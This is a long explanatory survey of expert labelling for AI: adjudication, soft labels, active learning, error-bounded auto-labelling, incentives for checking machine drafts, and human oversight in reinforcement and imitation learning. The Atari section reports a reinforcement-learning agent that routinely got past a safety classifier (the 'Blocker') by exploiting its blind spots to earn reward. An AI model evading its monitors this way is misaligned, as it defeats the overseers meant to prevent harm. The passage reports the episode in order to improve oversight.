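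Many disputes had recurring causes. Dust and lens marks looked like microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. The specialists also found that the official definitions were ambiguous in places, and many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise ones. For a related condition, some of them had been using a different rule about how close to the centre of vision a deposit had to be to count, a problem that more votes would have hidden.

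The final grades show that a vote can discard observations that the voters accept once someone points them out. They do not prove that the panel was right, because they came from the same three people.

Adjudication was too slow for the 1.6 million training images, so Krause and colleagues kept the existing grades for those and used 3,737 adjudicated images for tuning. Better labels also made it easier to see which changes improved the model. Sharper input images barely helped the model detect mild disease when it was measured against majority grades, but they raised its chance of scoring a diseased eye above a healthy one from 95.2% to 98.4% when it was measured against adjudicated grades.

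Some projects send disputes to a single senior expert instead. This is quicker, but the result depends on what information that person has. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists discussed the 12 cases they had disagreed on and settled five. A third specialist decided the other seven, but had less information than the first two because data-protection rules prevented access to the X-rays and full charts.

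The number of graders who label a dataset varies widely, even among commercial products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 167 datasets that developers had used to evaluate AI for eye images. Of these, 17% had one grader, 26% had two and 25% had three or more. The developers did not give a number for the rest.

### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues studied how a model changes depending on which expert labels its training data. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each labelled the same 60 hourly patient records, grading the patient's condition from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record gave the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, the oxygen supplied, and doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline. The researchers then used the same algorithm to train a separate model on each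 consultant's labels.

On the Glasgow data, agreement was fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383. The researchers then ran the 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. Agreement between the models was lower, at 0.236. The average kappa for pairs of models was 0.255, and the worst pair agreed slightly less than chance would predict. The models agreed less about the patients who left intensive care alive (0.174) than about those who died (0.267).

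The researchers found too little evidence that a hospital could avoid the problem by following a single "super expert". The consultants' labels were anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether the most senior doctors produced the best models. Instead, they measured how well each model reproduced its own consultant's labels on Glasgow records held back from training. They reasoned that if some consultants were reliably better, their models should do well in both hospitals. The correlation between the results at the two hospitals was 0.51, which they judged too weak to support the idea.

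With only 11 models, a correlation of 0.51 is weak evidence, compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. Also, a consultant whose labels are easy to reproduce is not necessarily a better doctor.

A model trained on the majority label of all 11 consultants did badly, classifying 25.4% of the Bern records correctly. The researchers then dropped every consultant whose own model had scored 0.7 or less on the Glasgow labels, took the majority label of those who remained, and trained again. The new model classified 43.8% correctly and beat almost all the individual consultants' models.

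They propose this as a general procedure. Every expert labels the same cases, and the developers test how well a model can learn each expert's labels. Before taking a vote, they exclude experts whose models fall below a set standard. For safety-critical systems, they would also test the model trained on each expert's labels on cases a panel has already answered.

The reasoning is that if a model cannot learn someone's labels, that person probably applies their own rules inconsistently. But a model can easily learn a consistent mistake, so someone who graded every patient B would pass the first test perfectly. Consultants who passed could still differ sharply. One gave the middle grade, C, to two of the 60 patients, and another gave it to 22. The models trained on their labels agreed poorly, with a kappa of only 0.27.

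The scoring also explains part of the gap. Only A counted as correct for a survivor and only E for a patient who died, so any model that tended to give middle grades scored badly. In a further test, the researchers used five hours of readings per patient and counted moderate grades towards one outcome or the other. The selective vote was then only slightly better than the full one.

Sixty records are very few for training a model with five possible answers, and E was rare among them. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their models performed poorly, perhaps partly because the dataset was small. They had no record of what happened to the Glasgow patients, and no consultant labelled the same record twice. The study is good evidence that the choice of expert can change a model a great deal, but weaker evidence for the remedy.

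### How label errors pass into a model

Training adjusts a model until its answers fit the labels, so the effect of a wrong label depends on whether the error follows a pattern. If labellers occasionally press the wrong key, the errors pull the model in different directions and largely cancel out, though the model needs more training examples. If they consistently mistake dust on a lens for disease, the model learns to make the same mistake. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that a model trained on a single labeller's labels learns that person's version of the standard.

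Random labelling errors do more damage when the probability threshold for flagging a case is very low. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 1% of healthy scans as positive. A model that fits those labels perfectly will give each healthy scan about a 1% chance of disease. If a missed case is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the correct threshold is about 0.2%, so the model will flag every scan.

### Slips, missing information and real ambiguity

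Adding labellers can correct one person's mistake by majority vote, but it cannot settle a case that has no clear answer. If 60% of qualified doctors would call a scan positive, asking 1,000 of them gives a more precise estimate of that share without bringing them any closer to agreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persisted as they collected more ratings.

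One way to tell a mistake from a borderline case is to show the same person the case twice. People usually correct a mistake the second time, but their answers on a borderline case may vary. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

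Experts can disagree because a case lacks information, which is easier to fix than true ambiguity. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 29,511 cases in which doctors had judged whether a chatbot's medical answer met a given criterion, and found that the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of them. Other doctors had sorted a subset of these cases by type of uncertainty. In that subset, the disagreement rate was 28.0% where the question was unclear or lacked context. It was only 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer, perhaps because doctors can agree that a question is open, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. However, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most cases had just two graders.

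Experts may also disagree because they want different things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists used the same detailed scoring guide and had trained together for 90 minutes, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. They disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention deficit disorder.

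Interviews showed why the psychiatrists' scores differed. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies two out of five for how clearly they conveyed the chatbot's limits, because they did not state outright that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply recommended professional help, so an average of their scores matches neither view. A stricter guideline could have made the scores agree, but someone would first have had to choose between the two standards.

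When a case is borderline, developers can keep the disagreement in the training data. If three of five experts say "positive", a "soft label" records this as 0.6, so the model does not learn to be certain where the experts were split. Keeping only the majority label can discard a lot of information. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, three people labelled 1,018 photographs, and 52.7% of the final labels came from a two-to-one vote.

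### Who does the labelling, and under what conditions

Most projects use their experts' time sparingly. For *Development of a deep learning model to automatically localize anatomic landmarks*, ten doctors decided whether ultrasound videos showed free fluid in the abdomen. Four people with undergraduate training in anatomy then drew boxes around structures in the frames, and a doctor checked the boxes. Medical students labelled the chest scans in *PatchChestCT*, and one senior physician reviewed all their work. Dividing the work this way saves money, but the reviewer's blind spots affect the whole dataset. Developers can also use another model for part of the labelling.

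Some projects rely almost entirely on one person to label the data. In the study by Warmer and colleagues, one surgeon labelled all 650 letters and a second surgeon saw a tenth of them, so 585 labels had no second opinion.

Experts make more mistakes when they are tired or overloaded. The 11-point fall in radiologists' accuracy between early and late morning, mentioned earlier under referral, would affect labels as much as diagnoses. Doctors also have to divide their attention between labelling and patients, and careful labelling takes longer than routine work. The retina specialists in Krause's study said their discussions were more precise than everyday practice.

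The effect of pay is less clear, though higher pay cannot make up for missing skills or unclear guidelines. Online workers often earn a fixed sum per task, which rewards speed. Test images with known answers are one way to guard against careless work. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* suggests that more training and higher rewards could improve the labels, but this would take more time and might reduce the number of participants.

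A shortage of specialists can limit the size of a dataset. Nagoor and colleagues recruited 15 clinicians over two years, and ten quit. The clinicians had to complete a course before they could see the patient data, then read 300 full notes alongside their hospital jobs. The five who finished took eight weeks on average, and the whole process lasted about 15 months. The researchers had planned the 300 notes as a pilot, but the notes became the final dataset. At least four of the five clinicians agreed on only 110 notes, which the researchers used as the reference for judging their models.

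## Dividing the labelling between experts and machines

Experts can rarely label everything a model could learn from. At three minutes a scan, 100,000 scans would take one radiologist 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and an independent second opinion on each scan would double that. Developers therefore must choose which cases the experts label. The rest can stay unlabelled, or a model can label them, with or without an expert checking its answers.

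### Active learning

Active learning, in which the model picks the examples for people to label, runs in a loop.

1. Experts label a small random set of examples, and developers train a first model on it.
2. The model scores every example in the unlabelled pool by how much a label is likely to improve it.
3. Experts label the examples with the highest scores.
4. The developers retrain the model on the enlarged set and return to step 2, until the budget runs out or the model stops improving.

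The simplest score is the model's uncertainty about each example, and choosing examples this way is called uncertainty sampling. If the model gives one scan a 52% chance of showing cancer and another a 99.9% chance, the expert labels the first, because a label for the second would probably just confirm the model's answer.

Query by committee uses several models and sends the expert the cases on which they disagree most. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, measure disagreement with a version of vote entropy that runs from 0 to 1:

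D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models, p_c is the share that gave label c, and the sum runs over the labels that at least one model gave. If six models all give the same label, D is 0. If one gives a different label, D is 0.25, and if they split evenly between two labels, it is 0.39. It reaches 1 only when all six give different labels.

Both methods miss errors that the models make confidently. Suppose the first random set contains no examples of a rare tumour. The model may then rate such tumours 99.9% likely to be harmless, so uncertainty sampling leaves them in the pool. A committee of models trained on the same examples will probably agree on the wrong answer. Retraining doesn't help, because no expert labels the cases that would correct the mistake. Developers can spend part of the budget on randomly chosen cases, but a random sample will seldom include a rare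 tumour.

Active learning is also designed to improve a model, not to ensure that a dataset is correct. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, point out that active learning gives no guarantee about the labels a model assigns to the remaining cases. Developers can't estimate the errors in those labels from the cases the experts labelled, because the model picked those cases for being difficult.

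### Probably approximately correct labelling

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents a method that limits the errors in the finished dataset. An existing model labels the cases it is sure of, and experts label the rest. The method uses a random sample to set how sure the model must be. For example, a hospital with 100,000 records could set the limit at 5% wrong labels.

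1. The model labels every record and gives each label an uncertainty score, such as one minus the probability of its chosen answer.
2. Experts label a random sample of 1,000 records, which reveals where the model was wrong.
3. The developers sort the records from least to most uncertain. For each possible threshold, they count the model's errors below it in the sample. If there are 30, then accepting every model label below that threshold would put wrong labels on an estimated 3% of the whole dataset.
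4. The sample may have been lucky, so they calculate an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate exceeds in at most 5% of samples. A simple approximation gives 0.03 + 1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000), or 3.9%.
5. They raise the threshold until the bound passes 5%. Here the 40th error takes it to 5.02%, so the threshold goes there. The model's labels stand below it, and experts label every record at or above it.

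With 95% probability, at most 5% of the labels in the resulting dataset are wrong. The developers examine thousands of possible thresholds, but only one bound needs to be correct. Errors can only accumulate as the threshold rises, so the true error rate passes 5% at a single point. The method fails only if the bound at that point is too low, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

The guaranteed error limit holds however good or bad the model is. If the model's uncertainty scores are useless, the experts have to label more records. But the guarantee depends on the experts being right, because the method treats their labels as the truth.

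Candès and colleagues tested the method on datasets that experts had already labelled, using GPT-4o for text and the image classifier ResNet-152 for ImageNet photographs. The target was 5%.

| Task | Wrong labels if the model does everything | Labels that experts were spared |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% |
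| Spotting misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% |

The models made similar numbers of mistakes on misinformation and photographs, but saved the experts three times as much work on the photographs. This is probably because the image classifier's scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. For the text tasks, the scores came from asking GPT-4o how confident it was.

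A simpler rule, accepting every machine label with a stated uncertainty below 10%, left 10.1% of the headline labels and 7.1% of the misinformation labels wrong. On ImageNet, it left only 3.2% wrong and spared the experts as much work as the new method did, but developers could not have known in advance that it would work there and fail on the headlines.

Using two models can save more expert labels than using one. On the political-bias articles, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, but choosing between them for each article saved 42%. The researchers trained the program that makes this choice to minimise the number of labels left for experts, rather than to pick the more accurate model. A model that was always right but always had low confidence would save no expert labels, because an expert would have to check all of its answers.

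### Results with newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both language models with much stronger ones, so these savings are out of date. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a three-way version with newer models. A fast model labels the easiest cases, a slower model that reasons at length before answering labels harder ones, and experts label the hardest. With two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this saved between 46% and 86% of the cost of expert labelling at a 5% target. Without the slower model, the savings were between 44% and 71%.

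Those percentages rest on generous assumptions. Zeng and colleagues used public test questions in general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, with the answer key in place of an expert. They assumed that an expert's answer costs the same as the longest answer the model was allowed to write, and they left out the cost of the expert labels used to set the thresholds.

Huang and colleagues tested a related method on a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which got 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems wrong. At a target error rate of 5%, the method accepted 95% of the model's answers. On a programming test, the same model was wrong only 2.3% of the time, and the method accepted every answer. Llama-3.1-70B, an older but larger model, got 28.9% of medical exam questions wrong, and the method accepted 55% of its answers at a looser target of 10%.

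Once a model is wrong less than 5% of the time, a 5% error target requires no expert labels beyond the sample. The amount of work left for experts then depends on how much stricter the target must be.

### What an overall error limit allows

A 1% error target on 100,000 records allows 1,000 wrong labels. If 500 of the records show a rare and dangerous disease, the model could label every one of them healthy and the dataset would still meet the target.

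This could easily happen if the model is confident when it misses the disease. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is always wrong but confident about one group of records, and always right but unsure about another. The experts then label all of the second group, which the model had already labelled correctly. If the first group is smaller than the permitted error, all of its wrong labels can stay in the dataset.

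Their remedy is to correct the uncertainty scores separately for each group, using a small set of expert labels. Grouping the political-bias articles by the leaning of their source raised the saving from 13.7% to 16.7%. But this works only for groups that somebody has thought of and that appear often enough in the sample.

Rare classes require a very large sample. To be 95% sure that a model mislabels less than 1% of a class, experts have to check about 300 examples of it and find no mistakes. If the class makes up one record in 1,000, a random sample needs about 300,000 records to include that many.

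The permitted errors are also concentrated in the labels that the model supplied. In the political-bias test, the model labelled only about 14 of every 100 articles, so a 5% error limit on the whole dataset allowed five of those 14 to be wrong. The limit would give no useful protection to a developer who trained a new model on the machine-made labels alone.

Huang and colleagues therefore limit the expected share of errors among the machine-made labels that their method accepts. They first identify the model's mistakes in a random sample that experts have checked. The method then accepts a new label if the model's confidence in it is much higher than its confidence in those mistakes. The exact cut-off depends on how often the model was wrong in the sample.

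Their limit applies to the average error rate over many runs, so the error rate on any single dataset can exceed it. In one test with a 10% target and a sample of 1,000, the error rate was above 10% in almost half the runs, but below 11.4% in nine runs out of ten. With a sample of ten, it was below 21.4% in nine runs out of ten.

Another problem is that if the model rarely errs, the sample may contain no mistakes to compare with. In one programming test, the model got one of 164 problems wrong. When the sample of 100 problems didn't include that one, the method accepted the model's answers to all 64 remaining problems, including the wrong answer. The resulting error rate was 1.6%, above the target of 1%.

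Developers can also apply the method separately to each known group, such as each hospital or make of scanner, and get a limit for each. They can't do this for a disease, because nobody knows which patients have it until the labelling is done.

### A guarantee for each class

Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, offer a limit on the labelling error for each true class. They worked on microscope slides, where pathologists identify the type of each cell. Only 2% of the 103,166 cells in their pancreas slide were hormone-making endocrine cells, so a method could mislabel most of these and still meet an overall error target.

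For each cell, the model lists every type that scores high enough to be plausible. If the list has at most one entry, the method accepts the model's best answer. Otherwise the cell goes to an expert, who sees the list as suggestions. Experts also label a random 10% of every batch, and the method uses these labels to adjust the score each type needs to be listed. If the list for an endocrine cell omits "endocrine", the required score for that type falls, which makes lists longer and sends more cells to experts. If the list includes it, the required score rises slightly. With a target miss rate of 10%, a miss moves the required score nine times as far as a hit, so the score settles only when about one list in ten omits the correct type.

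Up to 70% of cells in the lung slide needed no expert labelling, but the method accepted almost no machine labels for endocrine cells in the pancreas. This is the right behaviour when a model is unreliable on a rare class, although experts still have to label those cells.

The limit holds only in the long run, and rare classes take longest to reach it. Each pancreas batch had about 500 cells, so experts checked roughly one endocrine cell per batch. Zhang and colleagues mostly replayed existing slides, using gene measurements in place of the expert's answers. They also tested the method on 1,374 labels from a person working through a colon slide, but merged the rare cell types into one class because each was so scarce.

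Even a class-by-class limit is an average. A 10% limit for a dangerous disease lets the model mislabel one in ten patients who have it, and none of these methods limits the chance of error for an individual patient. Setting a very low threshold for sending records to experts would still miss sick patients whom the model confidently calls healthy.

### Correcting a machine's draft

Many projects have a model draft labels for the expert to check. Labelling software commonly supports this for images, video and text. The time saved depends on how often the draft is right. Suppose an expert takes five minutes to outline a tumour from scratch and one minute to check an outline. The average is 1.5 minutes, a saving of 70%, if one draft in ten needs redrawing, but 4.5 minutes, a saving of only 10%, if seven in ten do.

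Drafts can also cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It resembles automation bias in doctors who use a model's advice, but here the next model learns any error that experts leave in a draft. If experts label the test set from drafts too, the same error can remain there, and a model that repeats it is scored as correct. Two experts who correct the same draft may also agree because of the draft, which raises their kappa without making the labels more accurate.

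In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) designed a procedure to limit anchoring when labelling which claims in forum posts were worth fact-checking. One person and a language model labelled every claim separately. When they disagreed, a second person decided after seeing both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the machine.

This stops the judge from favouring the machine because it is a machine, but it also limits the saving. The model that agreed most often with the first person did so on about 59% of claims, leaving the judge at least 41% to label. That is about 1.4 human labels per claim, compared with at least two if another person had done the model's part. The judge also never saw claims on which the first person and the model had made the same mistake.

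A project can check for anchoring by having experts label a random set of cases without drafts and comparing those labels with the ones made from drafts. It can also insert deliberately wrong drafts and count how many the experts correct.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

Better drafts give people less reason to check them. Suppose a labeller values the effort of checking one draft at $0.50, and one draft in 1,000 is wrong. The labeller must check 1,000 drafts on average to find one error, so checking is worthwhile only if the reward for each error found is at least $500. If one draft in 100 were wrong, $50 would be enough.

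A $500 reward for each error caught would cost the employer an average of only $0.50 per draft. Many employers pay for accuracy instead, which is far more expensive. A labeller who accepts every draft unread is still right 999 times in 1,000, so a correct label would have to earn $500 more than a wrong one to make checking worthwhile. The employer would then owe that $500 on nearly every label.

Bastani and Cachon described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the amount needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the share of drafts that are wrong. Reducing wrong drafts from one in 100 to one in 1,000 therefore raises the minimum amount tenfold.

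More elaborate payment rules, such as a bonus for a perfect batch, may slow the rise but cannot stop it. Random spot checks don't solve the problem either, because the draft is nearly always right in the cases the employer checks. A $500 fine for each wrong label would give people a reason to check the draft, but the proof covers only payment rules under which pay cannot fall below zero.

Yin and colleagues propose planting wrong drafts at random and paying labellers a bonus for each one they correct. If checking a draft costs $0.50 and 5% of drafts contain a planted error, a $10 bonus covers the cost, because 5% of $10 is $0.50. The bonus stays at $10 however accurate the model becomes. The employer already knows the right answers to the planted cases, so it can keep any planted errors that labellers miss out of the dataset.

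Planted errors have to look like natural ones, or labellers will learn to spot them and ignore everything else. An employer can create them by altering correct drafts, which is easy to do in large numbers, or by reusing the model's past mistakes. Past mistakes are more realistic, but a very accurate model has made few.

The evidence so far comes from mathematics and from simulations in which all labellers respond to money in the same way and know how often the drafts are wrong. A salaried radiologist, by contrast, gets no bonus for each corrected scan. The employer could still plant errors to measure how many mistakes the radiologist catches, which the labels alone can't reveal because nearly all of them are correct anyway.

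### Using disagreement between models to direct experts

When experts can review only a few cases, disagreement between models is one way to choose which cases they see. By using this method to improve a project's labelling guidelines, He and colleagues made it possible for one expert decision to affect thousands of labels. The project sorted tutors' remarks in online mathematics lessons into 29 teaching moves, such as giving a hint, plus "none". Two education experts had written early guidelines and then spent six months labelling remarks and revising the guidelines.

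Six language models from different companies applied the early guidelines to 6,595 new remarks. The researchers selected 120 remarks on which the models disagreed, covering as many different confusions as they could. Each expert labelled 60 of these and explained every choice without seeing the models' answers. This took an average of 2.8 hours per expert. Another language model then rewrote the guidelines using the experts' labels and explanations.

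The six models labelled 4,032 other remarks under each version of the guidelines. Their combined labels matched the experts' labels 53.4% of the time with the early guidelines, 57.8% with the version the experts had revised for six months, and 64.9% with the version based on the contested remarks. The improvement was largest for the teaching moves the models had disagreed on most.

The researchers also tried having a model draft new guidelines for the experts to correct. This took only 53 minutes per expert but barely improved accuracy, which was 53.7% at best, compared with 53.1% for the model's draft alone. The model had to guess how to settle each disagreement, and the experts apparently conveyed less of their knowledge by correcting its wording than by deciding real cases.

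The experts did the short exercise after the six-month one and brought that experience to it, which weakens the comparison between the two. The study also covered only one project and two experts. Nobody tested 120 randomly chosen remarks, so the benefit may have come more from the written explanations than from the choice of cases. Even with the best guidelines, about a third of the labels were wrong, which is far too many for a dangerous task.

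There is better evidence that disagreement points to difficult cases. When He and colleagues had three models label 825 remarks that experts had already labelled, the models' accuracy fell as their disagreement rose. But asking one model to imitate different experts produced little variety, while models from different companies disagreed much more.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a label is right. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a project to label products for online shops, in which an expert reviewed the 11% of cases classed as disagreements. About two-thirds of those labels were wrong, and correcting them cut the estimated error rate for the whole dataset from 9.5% to 2.1%. If the expert was always right, every remaining error was in the cases classed as agreements, which the expert saw only in a small audit. A project that sends experts only disagreements would never find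 such errors, so experts should also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

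## Human intervention while a model learns by trial and error

The labelling methods described so far start from a fixed pool of examples. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent produces its own examples by acting. At each step it observes its situation, called the state, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. A robot arm can learn to plug in a cable this way without anybody programming the movement. But the agent begins by acting more or less at random, and it learns that an action is bad by trying it or a similar one. A car could not be trained on public roads if it had to hit pedestrians to learn to avoid them.

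Developers can let the agent make its early mistakes in a simulator, but simulators reproduce human behaviour poorly, and the most dangerous tasks often involve people. Without an adequate simulator, someone has to stop the agent before it does harm.

### Blocking dangerous actions in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether an agent could learn a task without a single catastrophe if a person watched every move. The experiment used old video games and agents far weaker than today's, but its method and its estimate of the human labour involved are still useful.

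1. The agent proposes an action, and a person decides whether it would be catastrophic, meaning unacceptable even once.
2. If so, the person substitutes a safe action, and the agent receives a penalty.
3. The computer stores every state and proposed action, with a label that records whether the person blocked it.
4. The developers use these labels to train a classifier, called the Blocker, to make the same decisions.
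5. Once the Blocker does well on labels held back from training, it takes over from the person permanently.

A false negative is a dangerous action that the Blocker lets through. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a very low threshold, which also blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent has enough freedom to learn.

Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose an event in each game to stand in for a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 of these events in each game.

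Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching slowed-down play for about four and a half hours. The Blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a single catastrophe. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell from 5,000 per million frames to 100.

The researchers also tried penalties without blocking, and these agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new examples. Once the agent stopped entering the forbidden zone, it no longer received the penalties that had taught it to stay out. Even after it mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. An agent therefore needs the Blocker for as long as it is learning,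 even if its recent record is good.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for most of the training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. The Blocker probably failed to detect the danger because this position looked unlike the others. The death rate rose almost to what it had been without oversight.

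The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

Correcting the labels was well worth the effort. The episode also shows why a test on held-back frames can be misleading here. A medical classifier that misses one case in 1,000 will probably keep missing about that many if its patients stay the same. But an agent that earns points by getting past a classifier will repeat whatever works, so it can end up exploiting a rare error routinely. The Pong Blocker worked even against an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone, but "too close to the bottom" is a much simpler rule than "about to die".

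### Why a safer agent makes labels more expensive

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, the agent attempted one catastrophe in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. Multiplying these gives about 15,900 seconds (4.4 hours) of watching, or just over two minutes for each catastrophe.

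Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days of continuous watching. Each example would have taken 22 hours, even though the rule to be learned was the same.

As the agent gets safer, each useful label takes more human effort to collect. Labellers face a similar problem when machine drafts are accurate. A better learning algorithm can increase the labour, because the agent may stop attempting catastrophes before the person has collected enough examples. Some dangers also appear late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, a harder Atari game, agents of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, and the researchers estimated that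 watching them would take at least a year.

One proposal is to use agents that look for dangers early in training, while a person is there to block dangerous actions. Another is to call the person only when the agent approaches a danger or an unfamiliar situation. But the program that decides when to call must recognize every new kind of danger, and the early Road Runner Blocker failed to do this.

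### Learning from an expert's corrections

An agent that starts by copying an expert can avoid an initial period of random behaviour. In the simplest kind of imitation learning, called behaviour cloning, developers record the expert's states and actions, then train a model on them using the actions as labels for the states.

A model's actions determine which situations it faces next. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of a car drifting towards the edge. If a model trained on these recordings makes a small steering error, it can end up in a situation for which it has no examples, where it is more likely to make another error.

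Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how errors can compound when a model imitates an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, and the model errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert visited. In the worst case, its first error leads to mistakes at every remaining step. The model has T chances to make that first error, which could affect up to T steps, so the expected number of extra mistakes can be as high as T²ε.

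Suppose instead that the model has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches by itself, and that an expert who took over after any one error could recover with at most u extra mistakes. The total over T steps is then at most uTε. With an error rate of 0.1%, a task of 100 steps and u = 5, the earlier limit is 10 mistakes and this one is 0.5. Doubling the length of the task raises them to 40 and 1.

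To get a low error rate in the situations the model reaches, Ross and colleagues devised DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation".

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first model on the recording.
2. The model performs the task, and the expert gives the correct action for each situation it reaches.
3. The developers add these answers to all the earlier ones, retrain the model and return to step 2.

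One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space so that a badly steered kart falls off. Training on more laps by the expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of corrections and never fell after 15.

The linear limit gives the least protection where mistakes are most serious. If nobody can recover from an error, u can be as large as T, and the limit again grows with the square of the task's length. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but nothing does this for a real car that leaves a mountain road.

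Later theory is mixed on how much corrections help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, an expert who answers questions during training gives no better guarantee than recordings alone. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that, with a suitable training method, the error of plain imitation can also grow only linearly with the length of the task. Their result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a model that can represent the expert's rule and applies one rule throughout the task.

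Robots are a harder case because they choose from a continuous range of movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that their errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the robot itself is stable. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), expert data from a wide enough range of situations can prevent this, but a different learning procedure alone cannot. Corrections are one way to collect such data.

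### Robots that learn from human takeovers

In the original DAgger, the model stays in control while the expert comments, so a poor model can still crash. Many researchers who train real robots use a "human-gated" version called HG-DAgger, in which an operator watches and can take over. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), the operator of a clothes-folding robot takes full control when the robot gets into an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor position and guides it back on course. The corrections are then added to the training data.

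*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines human takeovers with reinforcement learning. For most tasks, an operator gave 20 to 30 demonstrations and then supervised the robot's practice, taking over when it got stuck. The takeovers became shorter and less frequent as the robot improved. Most tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a computer's motherboard, took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, while fitting a timing belt took 6 hours.

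The robots then succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. Robots trained by imitation, mostly with a similar number of corrections, had an average success rate of 49.7%. Reinforcement learning did better because the robot also learned from the results of its own attempts and could improve on the operator's movements. The corrections also mattered. When the researchers replaced them with extra demonstrations, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the car dashboard task, although the robot still learned to flip an object in a pan every time.

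A hundred successes in a row are impressive, but a robot that fails 3% of the time would still achieve that in about one 100-attempt test out of 20. The result also depends on how much the task varies. In *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), HIL-SERL succeeded 94% of the time on a simulated task when the starting positions were similar, but only 2% when they varied widely. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), four people supervised HIL-SERL on two simulated tasks, and it learned neither within the practice allowed.

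Ankile and colleagues also encountered the labour problem from the Atari experiment. As a robot improves, its operator has less to correct. One of their policies succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. An operator would see about 14 failures in 100 attempts spread evenly over all positions, but about 53 if every attempt started in the difficult quarter.

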